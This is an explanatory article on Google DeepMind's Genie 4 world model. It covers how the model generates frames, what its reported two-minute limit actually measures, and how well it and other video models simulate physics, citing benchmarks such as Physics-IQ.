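# Genie 4: how long its generated worlds stay consistent, and how well it simulates physics and human motion

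## What is Genie 4, and how does it generate a world frame by frame?

Google DeepMind's Genie 4 is a world model, here meaning an AI model that generates what an environment will look like next, given its past and the user's actions. The user describes a place in words, and Genie 4 generates video of it that changes as the user moves around. The model makes each frame on the spot from the frames it has already made and the user's latest input, so no one has to design the place beforehand. Researchers call this frame-by-frame, or autoregressive, generation.

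Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the model in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026 and advertised its physics and natural human motion. The press article *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes.

### A session with Genie 4

A session starts from a text description, an image, or both. The sample prompts on Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, range from one sentence about a crane walking across snow to several paragraphs that specify the lens, the lighting, and a list of things that must never appear. Some describe the environment and the character separately, such as the Royal Opera House just after a show and a member of the audience. Another prompt includes a picture of a saxophonist on a floating platform, to be used as the exact first frame.

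From then on, the user steers with a keyboard and mouse, and can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera or add a character while the scene is running.

Genie 4 outputs a continuous stream of video. The resolution is 720p, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on Google's blog and two technology outlets, gives the frame rate as 24 per second and the format as widescreen only. Genie 4 also generates sound for the video, including background noise and characters' speech.

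On a fast connection, Genie 4 takes roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to show the effect of a key press and one to two seconds to show a typed change, 凤凰网 reported. At 24 frames per second, the key-press delay lasts about 5 to 12 frames, so a player who presses the key to turn left sees several more frames of the old heading before the view turns. Players cannot return to a session once it ends.

When Genie 4 was announced in October, only Google's trusted testers could use it. On 18 November 2026, Google opened it to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). They use it through Project Genie, a web app for exploring worlds made by Genie models. Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan can join a waiting list. Project Genie launched in January 2026 only for adult Ultra subscribers in the United States,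 according to Google's *Project Genie*, and later opened to adults worldwide on the $200 version of the plan, according to Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*.

Developers got access to Genie 4 on 19 November through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API (Google's programming interface to its models). There is no free tier, and generated video costs about $6.05 a minute. Developers can run two, five or ten sessions at once, depending on how much they spend with Google.

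### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Genie 1 appeared in early 2024. It learned how interactive environments behave from unlabelled video, without action labels or a game engine, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). This was new. Ordinary footage doesn't record which buttons a player pressed, so a model that needs that information can learn only from specially recorded play. Genie 1's worlds were two-dimensional. In December 2024, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, moved to three-dimensional worlds that start from a single image and respond to keyboard and mouse. Genie 2 produced 360p video, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 at 720p and 24 frames per second, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, called it DeepMind's first world model to allow interaction in real time. Genie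 3 also introduced the ability to change a running world by typing. Genie 4 has the same published resolution and reported frame rate as Genie 3.

DeepMind built the Genie series largely to give AI agents worlds to practice in. An agent controls these worlds through the same inputs a person would use. In one Genie 2 demonstration, DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA was told to open a blue door, and it did so by sending keyboard and mouse inputs to the world model. Genie 3 worked the same way, receiving the agent's movements but not its goal.

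### The generation loop

DeepMind has described how its Genie models generate each new frame in most detail for Genie 2. That description is still the best guide to how these models work, though Genie 4 may differ from it on any point.

A single 720p frame contains 1280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers, and a real-time model must generate 24 such frames every second. Working on the pixels directly would take a lot of computation. Genie 2 therefore uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent frame, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from it. In some systems, one latent frame represents several consecutive video frames. The model generates only latent frames, which the decoder then turns into pixels for display.

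A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models, generates the frames. It produces each one using only its context, which consists of past latent frames, past actions and, in the later Genies, text. During training, a causal mask keeps each frame from drawing on later frames, which do not exist yet when the model is in use.

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The user presses a key, for example W to walk forward.
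2. The transformer takes in the context together with that action.
3. It produces one new latent frame.
4. The decoder turns the latent frame into pixels, and these go to the screen.
5. The new latent frame joins the context, and the next pass begins.

The first pass needs something to start from. For Genie 2, the image generator Imagen 3 produced a picture from a text prompt, and the encoder compressed it into the first latent frame. Text can also be added during a run. In a robotics demonstration with Genie 4, a Gemini model writes a plan, and the simulation receives the plan's steps as captions while it renders.

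One continuous run of the model on its own output is a rollout. Writing $z_t$ for the latent frame at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $c$ for the opening image or text, the probability of a whole rollout is a product of single steps:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T,\,c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1},\,a_1,\dots,a_t,\,c)$$

Each factor depends on frames the model generated earlier. After the opening image, the model receives no real video to correct them. At 24 frames per second, a one-minute rollout has 1,440 frames, which requires 1,440 passes through the loop if each latent frame stands for one video frame.

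Genie 2 carries out step 3 by diffusion, a method that image and video generators also use. In training, the developers take latent frames from real video and add random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to erase the picture completely. The network learns to estimate the clean frame from the noisy one. To generate a new frame, the program starts with pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time until the latent frame is clean. The context guides every estimate, so the new frame fits the earlier frames and the key that the user has just pressed.

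Because the starting noise is random, the same past and the same key press can lead to different next frames. This matters most where the context leaves things open. If the user walks round a corner that no earlier frame has shown, the model might generate a courtyard or an alley, and whichever it generates becomes part of the past. The model also has to generate frames when the user does nothing. In one of the outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has taken no action.

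A model with this much freedom could easily neglect the controls, since a character who keeps standing still is often a perfectly likely continuation. Genie 2 counters this with classifier-free guidance. In the usual form of the technique the network makes two estimates at each step, one with the action in its input and one without, and the program then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat z = \hat z_{\text{without}} + w\,(\hat z_{\text{with}} - \hat z_{\text{without}}), \qquad w > 1$$

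A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the key press more closely. Parker-Holder and colleagues demonstrated this control by starting several rollouts from the same frame and giving each a different series of actions, which produced different videos.

All this has to happen quickly, because a real-time model running at 24 frames per second has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. The Genie 2 samples that DeepMind published came from a slower version of the model. A distilled version, which imitates the slower one's output but needs less computation, ran in real time but produced worse pictures. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explained that Genie 3 had the added difficulty of a history that grows during the session, because each new frame must take that history into account and the model has to go through the relevant parts of it several times a second.

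### Clip generators and game engines

An ordinary video generator typically also uses diffusion on latent frames, but it denoises all the frames of a clip together. The beginning and end of the clip can therefore adjust to each other during denoising. If a woman is to leave the room in a red coat, for example, the early frames can come to include the coat. However, nobody can intervene partway through the clip, because the last frame is settled at the same moment as the first. Genie generates frames one after another, so the user can act at any point, but frames already on the screen are final, and the model has to continue from them even if they contain a mistake. Parker-Holder and Fruchter regard generating frame by frame as generally the harder technical problem, since inaccuracies tend to accumulate.

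A game engine also differs in that it stores the scene. The computer's memory holds the shape and position of every wall and chair, and the engine calculates the view from wherever the camera is. When the player turns away from a chair and back again, the engine draws the same chair from the same stored data. Some AI methods, such as neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting, also store a scene. They build an explicit three-dimensional representation, usually from photographs, and render views of it. Genie 3 has no such representation. According to 凤凰网, Genie 4 doesn't build lasting 3D objects either, and generates each frame from a rolling window of past material. A chair behind the player therefore exists only in earlier frames, for as long as the model can still use them.

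Oasis, an early system of this type released by Decart and Etched in 2024, imitated the building game Minecraft by generating each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground, the model replaced the surroundings with a new world. This happened because a frame full of blue sky contains no information about the hills underneath it, and Oasis had no map of the world.

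Working without a stored scene also has advantages. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say frame-by-frame generation makes Genie 3's worlds more dynamic and richer than stored 3D scenes. A game studio has to model a courtyard and program the rain before either can appear in a game. A model that has learned from video what rain looks like can generate it from a typed request, without any code written for rain.

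### What DeepMind has not published

Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 doesn't give the model's architecture, size, training data, resolution or frame rate, and it mentions no technical report or model card (the document in which developers usually record how they built and tested a model). The 720p figure comes from Google's announcement to developers, while the 24 frames per second and the rolling window come from a second-hand account by 凤凰网. The product page also doesn't state how long that window is, how many video frames go into one latent frame, or whether Genie 4 uses diffusion.

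Google charges $17.50 per million tokens of generated video, or $6.05 a minute. That works out to about 346,000 tokens a minute, or 240 per frame at 24 frames per second. These are billing units, though, and may be unrelated to the size of a latent frame.

Genie 4 probably still runs some version of the Genie 2 loop, since Parker-Holder, Ball and Fruchter are among its core contributors and the only available account of how it works describes frame-by-frame generation. But DeepMind also writes that Gemini Omni, a model from its Gemini family, "anchors" the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. DeepMind doesn't explain whether the two models share weights or training data, or whether Gemini Omni runs alongside Genie 4 during a session. Published research on other frame-by-frame models can explain why such systems go wrong, but it doesn't show which of the known remedies, if any,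 DeepMind built into Genie 4.

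## What exactly lasts two minutes, and is it twice what Genie 3 managed?

When DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026, press reports agreed that it manages two minutes, double what Genie 3 could do, but differed on what lasts that long. Some reported that a scene stays consistent for two minutes, and others that an experience can run for two minutes. According to Google's developer documentation, a Genie 4 session stops after 120 seconds, which supports the claim about running time. That is twice the 60-second limit that Google put on Genie 3 sessions in its consumer app until November. The longer limit doesn't show that Genie 4's worlds stay consistent for twice as long, or that the model remembers twice as far back.

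### Session length, consistency duration and memory window

Session length is how long one generated world can run before the product stops it. The company sets this limit, and anyone can time it. Consistency duration is how long a running world keeps its look, layout and objects without a noticeable break. This is harder to measure because it depends on what the user does and how closely they look. The memory window is how long after something leaves the view the model can still reproduce it.

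Suppose sessions run for two minutes and the model's memory window is one minute. Ten seconds in, the player glimpses a red kettle on a stove and walks out of the kitchen. If the player returns at 0:50, the kettle has been out of view for 40 seconds, and the model can still use the frames that show it. If the player returns at 1:30, the gap is 80 seconds, so the model has to generate the stove without those frames and might put a blue kettle or a saucepan on it. The world would then be inconsistent, even though the session is still running and the picture may be as sharp as ever.

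Another player might stand in front of the kettle for the full two minutes. The model then never has to reproduce anything that has gone out of view, but the kettle can still slowly change shape if small errors feed into later frames. A single consistency figure therefore covers at least two kinds of failure, and a player who explores a lot will probably see inconsistencies sooner than one who stands still.

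### The figures for Genie 2 and Genie 3

In December 2024, Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that Genie 2 could generate consistent worlds for up to a minute, though most of the examples they showed lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget later called the minute a theoretical limit because in practice the model often started to hallucinate much earlier. Genie 2's memory was limited to around 10 seconds in most simulations, according to the press article *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations*.

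For Genie 3, DeepMind published a figure for each of the three durations. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote in August 2025 that its environments "remain largely consistent for several minutes", that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute, and that it supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. They didn't explain how these were measured, or how much could change in a world that was still "largely" consistent. Their illustration shows an ancient Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building go in and out of view but look the same throughout. This is decent evidence that the model can remember something for part of a minute, but it doesn't show what happens after several minutes.

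DeepMind repeated the claim at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. According to the abstract for *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the model stays consistent "for minutes of continuous interaction".

At that point only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. Google opened it to subscribers through Project Genie in January 2026 and limited each generation to 60 seconds. Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie* describes a progress bar at the top of the screen that shows how much time is left. When the time ran out, users could download a video or generate the world again from the same prompts, but the new version could differ, so they couldn't rely on restarting to continue exploring the same world.

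Some worlds didn't last even that long. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, tried Genie 3 in February on a scene of the Dust Bowl, the drought that hit the American plains in the 1930s. The scene felt spatially coherent, with consistent lighting and plausible buildings, for about the first thirty seconds, far short of several minutes. As the tester kept moving, the textures softened and the shapes became less definite. This was one person's impression of one scene, so it is weak evidence of how long Genie 3's worlds last on average.

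DeepMind staff discussed the problem at the Game Developers Conference (GDC) in March 2026. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* reported that the worlds ran smoothly at first and lost coherence after a few minutes. DeepMind had made much the same claim in August 2025, when it said the worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, though the headline presents it as an admission. The Genie 3 team had also acknowledged at launch that a model should ideally remain consistent for hours.

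Google then raised the session limit for Genie 3. Since 18 November 2026, Project Genie users have been able to explore for up to three minutes per generation, according to *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026), which summarizes Google's post.

### Where the two minutes come from

The news site gen-ai.news summarised two press reports published on the day Genie 4 was announced, and the summaries differ on whether the two-minute limit applies to a scene's consistency or to the length of a session. *Google's Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026), apparently based on TechCrunch's report, says the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), which appears to draw on The Verge, says the maximum length of an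 experience has doubled from one minute to roughly two.

How long a simulation runs is easily confused with how long it stays consistent. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, also cites The Verge, but says Genie 4 keeps a *coherent scene* for up to two minutes. It compares this with the trial version of Genie 3, presumably Project Genie, where sessions then lasted 60 seconds. Another Chinese report, 杨's *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* (2026), doesn't address consistency and says the length of a single simulation has increased from about one minute to two.

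The most exact figures come from Google's developer documentation, as 凤凰网 reported on 20 November. A session can last at most 120 seconds, and visual coherence and object permanence are best in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

Only the session limit is two minutes. The separate range of 45 to 90 seconds means that a developer who plans a full two-minute scene should expect somewhere between the last 30 and the last 75 seconds to be less reliable than what came before. A world won't necessarily break by the 90th second, but the size of the drop is unclear, since "best" could be followed by a slight decline or a severe one.

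### DeepMind's "around a minute"

DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 lists support for "around a minute of continuous interaction, rather than extended sessions" under "Limited interaction duration". That is half the limit in Google's developer documentation.

DeepMind changed both halves of the sentence for Genie 4, so it isn't left over from Genie 3. In March 2026, the Genie 3 version of the page listed "a few minutes of continuous interaction, rather than extended hours". Taken literally, the new sentence gives Genie 4 a shorter interaction time than Genie 3.

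The sentence about a minute could instead have been written in October and now be outdated. The page mentions that Genie 4 is available in Project Genie and the Gemini API, so DeepMind edited it after the November release. But some of its text is older, such as the responsibility section, which still describes giving the model to trusted testers "before we release the model more broadly". Even an October date wouldn't fully explain the conflict, since the press was already reporting two minutes on the day of the announcement.

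"Around a minute" could also mean how long Genie 4 works well. That would fit the developer documentation, since a minute falls within its range of 45 to 90 seconds. But "supports" is an odd word for a recommendation.

Or Google may allow shorter sessions in Project Genie than it allows developers. The summary by overfeed.news includes the new three-minute limit for Genie 3 but no limit for Genie 4. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes six sentences from the same post, none of which gives a duration. The 120-second limit applies to developers, but it isn't clear whether it also applies to subscribers, so the conflict between one minute and two remains unresolved.

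The table sorts the published figures by what they describe. Figures from the October press reports appear under the quantity named in each report, even where the reporter may have meant something else.

| Model | Quantity | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | Consistency duration | Up to 1 minute; most examples 10–20 seconds long | Parker-Holder and colleagues, December 2024 |
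| Genie 2 | Memory window | About 10 seconds in most simulations | *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations*, August 2025 |
| Genie 3 | Session length (research preview) | A few minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025 |
| Genie 3 | Consistency duration | Several minutes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025 |
| Genie 3 | Memory window | Up to 1 minute | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025 |
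| Genie 3 | Consistency duration | "Minutes" | NeurIPS, 2025 |
| Genie 3 | Session length (Project Genie) | 60 seconds | Google, January 2026 |
| Genie 3 | Consistency duration | About 30 seconds in one test | Starling Lab, February 2026 |
| Genie 3 | Consistency duration | A few minutes | TweakTown, on GDC, March 2026 |
| Genie 3 | Session length (Project Genie) | Up to 3 minutes | overfeed.news, November 2026 |
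| Genie 4 | Consistency duration | Up to 2 minutes | gen-ai.news, apparently from TechCrunch, and 虎嗅网, October 2026 |
| Genie 4 | Session length | About 2 minutes | gen-ai.news, apparently from The Verge, and 杨, October 2026 |
| Genie 4 | Session length (developers) | At most 120 seconds | 凤凰网, November 2026 |
| Genie 4 | Period of best consistency | First 45–90 seconds | 凤凰网, November 2026 |
| Genie 4 | Continuous interaction, possibly session length | Around 1 minute | DeepMind's product page, edited November 2026 |
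| Genie 4 | Memory window | No figure given | DeepMind's product page, edited November 2026 |

### Double of what?

As a comparison of session lengths, "double" was right in October, when Genie 4 allowed 120 seconds and Project Genie allowed 60. About three weeks later, Google raised the limit for Genie 3 to 180 seconds, so a developer's session with Genie 4 is now two-thirds as long as a subscriber's session with Genie 3.

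DeepMind's own figures don't support "double" as a claim about consistency. If Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for several minutes, say three, double would be six minutes, which is three times as long as a Genie 4 session can run. The October comparison only works if it starts from one minute, which was the app's limit.

A longer session can also make a model look more consistent than it did before, even if the model hasn't changed. Let $C$ be the time for which a world would hold together if it could keep running, and $S$ the session length. The longest consistent run that a user can observe is

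$$C_{\text{observed}} = \min(C, S)$$

If a model's worlds stay consistent for 180 seconds, users of an app with 60-second sessions see only 60 seconds of consistency. If the company raises the limit to 120 seconds, they see 120. The observed figure has doubled, although $C$ was 180 seconds all along. A reporter who tried both versions could honestly write that the scene now stays consistent for twice as long.

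Genie 4 could easily be more consistent than Genie 3 in a fair comparison, but the published figures can't settle the matter because they use different standards. In its launch announcement for Genie 3, DeepMind called the model's worlds "largely consistent" for several minutes. The 45 to 90 seconds given in Genie 4's documentation for paying developers is when quality is at its best, which is a stricter standard. Comparing the two figures directly could make Genie 4 look worse than it is.

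Genie 3's memory reaches back up to a minute, but DeepMind's product page lists no memory figure for Genie 4, so the two can't be compared on memory. A reader could easily mistake the doubled session length for doubled memory, because Genie 3's memory window and its original session limit in Project Genie were both about one minute.

In a 60-second session, everything the user has seen is less than a minute old. If Genie 3's memory really did reach back a full minute, its users could never have been away from a place long enough for the model to lose it. In a three-minute session, someone who leaves a village square after 20 seconds and returns at the end has been away for 2 minutes 40 seconds. Unless Google has also extended the memory window, the model will have to make up the square again. The same would happen in a two-minute Genie 4 session if its memory lasts only a minute. Longer sessions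 may therefore make a model's memory seem worse, because users have more time to notice what it has lost.

### Why Google limits sessions

A session limit can be a way to ration computing power, so it doesn't necessarily show when worlds start to break. Google said the 60-second cap would help more people try Project Genie, because each session uses a dedicated chip, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*.

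If one chip serves one user at a time, it can handle 60 one-minute sessions, 30 two-minute sessions or 20 three-minute sessions in an hour, ignoring the time it takes to start each world. Google would need three times as many chips to give the same number of people three minutes each instead of one.

A user who stands still doesn't free the chip, because the model has to keep generating frames. Closing the web page or losing the connection doesn't immediately stop the generation or the charges either, 凤凰网 reported, citing Google's documentation for developers. The developer's program has to end the session explicitly. A full 120-second session costs about $12.10, so the limit also keeps a forgotten session from becoming very expensive.

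Later frames would take more computation than earlier ones if the history kept growing, but Genie 4 reportedly limits it to a rolling window. Once the window is full, the hundredth second should need about as much computation as the ninetieth. A longer session then costs more mainly because it occupies the chip for longer.

Quality is probably another reason for the limit. Google listed the 60-second limit among Genie 3's "known areas for improvement", along with imperfect physics and characters that are hard to control. Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use AI tools, says declining quality is the most important reason for the limit. It cites no source for this, although Starling Lab's scene did start to degrade after about half a minute.

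Cost looks like at least part of the reason Genie 3 subscribers first got only 60 seconds. Five months earlier, in August 2025, DeepMind had already described worlds that lasted several minutes. The later increase to three minutes brought the app closer to that description. Google may have found more chips, made the model cheaper to run or improved its consistency, but the new limit alone isn't enough to tell which.

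Google lets developers continue using Genie 4 for at least 30 seconds beyond the period it recommends. If the limit were only meant to hide declining quality, 90 seconds would have been a more natural choice.

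## How good is Genie 4's physics?

Genie 4 can generate convincing collisions, splashes and fluttering cloth, but DeepMind hasn't published any measurements of its physics, and there appear to be no independent ones. The evidence is written claims, short demonstration videos, and studies of other video models. Those studies found that a model can make very realistic video in which objects move wrongly.

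On its product page, DeepMind promises objects that collide, water that flows and trees that sway in the wind. Google also says Genie 4 can simulate aerodynamics, as Gangwar reported. Genie 3 could already model water and lighting, according to the NeurIPS abstract. Genie 4 produces more realistic scenes than Genie 3 from the same prompts, according to 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), a Chinese press report on the launch. But a scene can look more realistic and still contain incorrect motion.

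### Looking right and being right

Motion is physically plausible if it looks right to a viewer, and physically accurate if it matches measured or calculated behaviour. A falling ball can look right even when its speed is far from the calculated value.

If someone drops a ball from a height $h$ of 2 metres, and gravity $g$ is 9.81 m/s², the fall takes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2}{9.81}} \approx 0.64 \text{ seconds}$$

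Air resistance barely matters over this distance. At 24 frames per second, the ball lands after about 15 frames.

Now suppose that a world model generates the same fall and the ball takes 20 frames, or 0.83 seconds. The difference is less than a fifth of a second, and few viewers would notice anything odd. But the gravity that this fall implies is

$$g_{\text{implied}} = \frac{2h}{t^2} = \frac{4}{0.83^2} \approx 5.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

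which is about 41% too weak. The error is larger than it looks because gravity depends on the square of the time. Miscounting by one frame would put the answer anywhere from 5.2 to 6.4 m/s², still well short of 9.81.

This calculation needs the height of the fall, which a viewer of a generated world usually doesn't know. If the ball fell from 3.4 metres instead of 2, 20 frames would be right. So a viewer who sees a slow fall can assume the ledge is a bit higher than it looks, and the scene stays plausible.

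You can test a simulated fall without knowing its height. Whatever the strength of gravity, a ball dropped from rest should cover a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time, and a ball dropped from twice the height should take about 1.41 times as long to land.

### What the demonstrations can establish

DeepMind's physics demonstrations include a watermelon being hit and maple seeds falling, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026). A third demonstration, set in a crowded country railway station, mainly tests how people move.

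The watermelon prompt describes a whole melon on a stone plinth in a sunny courtyard. Breaking it open is fairly demanding, because the model has to generate an inside that no earlier frame has shown and send the pieces off in believable directions. The prompt also specifies airborne droplets "in crisp slow motion", so viewers can't tell whether the pieces fall slowly because of the camera effect or because the model has made gravity too weak. They also can't tell from the video whether the pieces would add up to one watermelon.

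Maple seeds are a good subject for a demonstration of aerodynamics because they spin as they fall, and the wing produces lift that slows them to roughly a metre per second. A model that has learned from video can reproduce the spin without calculating any lift. The spin would also be hard to check. At 24 frames per second, a seed that turns 15 times a second appears in fewer than two frames per turn, so even perfectly accurate video would show a jumble of angles. The speed of descent would be easier to measure if the scene contained something of known size.

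In another demonstration, a long stream of pink satin curves through a meadow. The prompt already describes much of the motion, saying that the fabric "billows, ripples, and lifts softly" as the wind moves beneath its folds. The video can therefore show that Genie 4 generates cloth motion from a description, but it is a weak test of whether Genie 4 can predict how wind moves cloth. A better test would describe only the fabric and the wind, then change the wind to see whether the cloth responds.

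Some of DeepMind's prompts ask for things that wouldn't happen in reality. In one, a robot arm dispenses liquid into a lab plate, setting off tiny electric sparks. Another asks for a river of flowing blue glass, and 智东西 reports that a deer wades across it to the sound of running water. Nobody can measure how accurate the river's motion is, because there is no real one to compare it with. These scenes may be what the user wanted, but they show that the text can override ordinary physics.

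This could be a problem for robotics. 雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a Chinese analysis of the launch, describes a hypothetical case in which a robot arm uses a pipette twice, once above the correct well of the plate and once off to the side. If the instruction describes a successful transfer, the model might show success both times. Both videos could look coherent, but a robot trained on them would not learn that the pipette has to be above the correct well.

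DeepMind says all its recordings are of real-time interactions, which makes them stronger evidence than footage that a slower version of the model might have produced. It also says "Sequences shortened" but doesn't state where it made the cuts, so a viewer who counts frames can't be sure that none are missing. Nor does it state how many attempts it recorded. If Genie 4 broke the watermelon convincingly only once in ten tries, twenty tries would still give DeepMind an 88% chance of at least one good clip. A demonstration can therefore show that the model can do something without showing how often it succeeds.

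Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that DeepMind's launch examples came with no reproducible physics benchmark comparing the model's output with measured motion. The product page doesn't contain one either. Its list of limitations has no entry specifically for physics, and the closest item concerns complex interactions between users, independent agents and shared environments. 智东西 does list complex physical interaction among the things that still need improvement.

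### How a model can learn motion without equations

During training, a video model receives part of a video and predicts the rest. Training adjusts the network whenever the prediction differs from the real footage. Objects in the footage fall in a regular way, which helps the model predict the next frame even though it isn't given any rules about gravity.

Let $y_n$ be the distance that a ball has fallen by frame $n$, and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. Then

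$$y_{n+1} = y_n + (y_n - y_{n-1}) + g\,\Delta t^2$$

In each frame, the falling ball moves as far as it did in the previous frame, plus a fixed extra distance of about 1.7 centimetres at 24 frames per second. A network can learn this pattern from examples without representing force. It needs at least two earlier frames to estimate the ball's speed, and some clue to scale, such as a door or a person, because 1.7 centimetres covers more pixels in a close-up than in a distant shot.

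The same kind of training works for smoke, satin and splashing water, although the patterns are far more complicated.

It works less well when the outcome depends on something that the camera can't see. Suppose a ball rolls at 2 m/s into a second ball at rest, and the collision is perfectly elastic, so that no energy is lost. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $v_1$ is the first ball's speed, its velocity afterwards is

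$$v_1' = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v_1$$

The first ball stops if both balls have the same mass, and rolls back at 1 m/s if the second is three times as heavy. A hollow ball and a solid one can look identical, so the frames before the collision don't determine which outcome is correct, and the model has to generate a plausible one. If the balls meet again later, it might generate an outcome that implies a different mass, unless it uses the first collision.

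Friction causes the same difficulty. A box sliding across a floor at 2 m/s stops after about 0.7 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, and after about 2 metres if it is 0.1. The floor's appearance is a clue, since ice is usually more slippery than carpet, but a waxed wooden floor can look much like an unwaxed one.

Rare events are also hard to simulate, because there is less video to learn from. Many hours of video show people walking, but few show a bridge collapsing, and the footage may be unrepresentative. For example, people often film breaking glass in slow motion, and movies edit their explosions. DeepMind hasn't published Genie 4's training data, so nobody outside the company can check which events the data covers well.

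Conserved quantities are hard to keep constant over longer periods. The total energy of a closed system stays the same, and so does the volume of water poured from a jug into a glass. A frame-by-frame model has no stored total to check its next frame against. If it gave a swinging pendulum just 0.1% too much energy in every frame, the pendulum's energy would more than quadruple within a minute. Real errors probably wouldn't all go in one direction, but nothing in the generation loop forces them to cancel out. Physics engines also make small numerical errors, but their programmers can measure the total energy and choose a method that keeps it stable.

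### Do video models learn laws or copy examples?

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew in an arc. They used up to 3 million videos for each type of motion. Because the videos were simulated, the researchers knew the correct velocity and could compare it with the velocity in the model's output.

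The models became very accurate when the test balls had sizes and speeds within the range of the training data, and more data helped. Errors were at least ten times as large for balls that were larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training, and bigger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

Another experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model on slow and fast balls, but no speeds in between, then gave it the opening frames of a ball moving at a medium speed. The ball should have kept that speed, but in the generated video it often sped up or slowed down towards a speed from the training data. The model had apparently learned to continue the most similar example rather than learning that a ball keeps its velocity when nothing acts on it.

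For the models, similarity depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape. If all the blue objects in training were squares and all the red ones were balls, a blue ball could turn into a blue square.

More encouragingly, Kang and colleagues found that a model can handle new combinations of familiar objects if its training is varied enough. They built scenes from eight kinds of objects, such as balls, bars and jars, and tested the model on combinations it hadn't seen. When they increased the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that human judges found abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. The judges assessed plausibility, so the motion in the remaining 90% may not have been accurate.

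Genie 4 is almost certainly much larger than these models and trained on much more varied video, so fewer everyday scenes will be unlike its training data. That should make its physics better in ordinary situations. But this wouldn't show that Genie 4 has learned general laws, and an unusual prompt may call for a scene unlike anything it was trained on.

### Scores on real video

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from real footage, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 scenarios involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each scenario twice from each of three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

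The model sees either the first three seconds or a single frame of a real video, and generates the next five seconds. The benchmark then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how much the pixels differ. Two real takes of the same event don't match perfectly, so the researchers set 100% at the level of agreement between them. A generated video that looks fine but shows the wrong outcome gets a low score.

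The table gives some of the scores. Google made VideoPoet and Lumiere, and OpenAI made Sora. Sand AI released MAGI-1 a few months after the benchmark (*MAGI-1: Autoregressive Video Generation at Scale*, 2025). MAGI-1 is the closest of these models to Genie because it generates video in successive chunks, each based on the earlier ones.

| Model | Score from one frame | Score from three seconds of video |
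|---|---|---|
| Sora | 10.0% | – |
| Lumiere | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| VideoPoet | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| MAGI-1 | 30.2% | 56.0% |

Sora had the lowest physics score in the original study but the most realistic videos. Motamed and colleagues showed a multimodal language model pairs of real and generated videos and asked which one was generated. The model was right about Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. So visual realism is a poor guide to physical accuracy, at least for the models in that study.

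All the models with two scores did better when given real motion instead of a single frame, and MAGI-1's score almost doubled. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so missing information explains part of MAGI-1's low one-frame score. The one-frame scores are the fairer comparison for Genie 4, because it typically starts from text or a single image, and any motion it has to work from after that is motion it generated.

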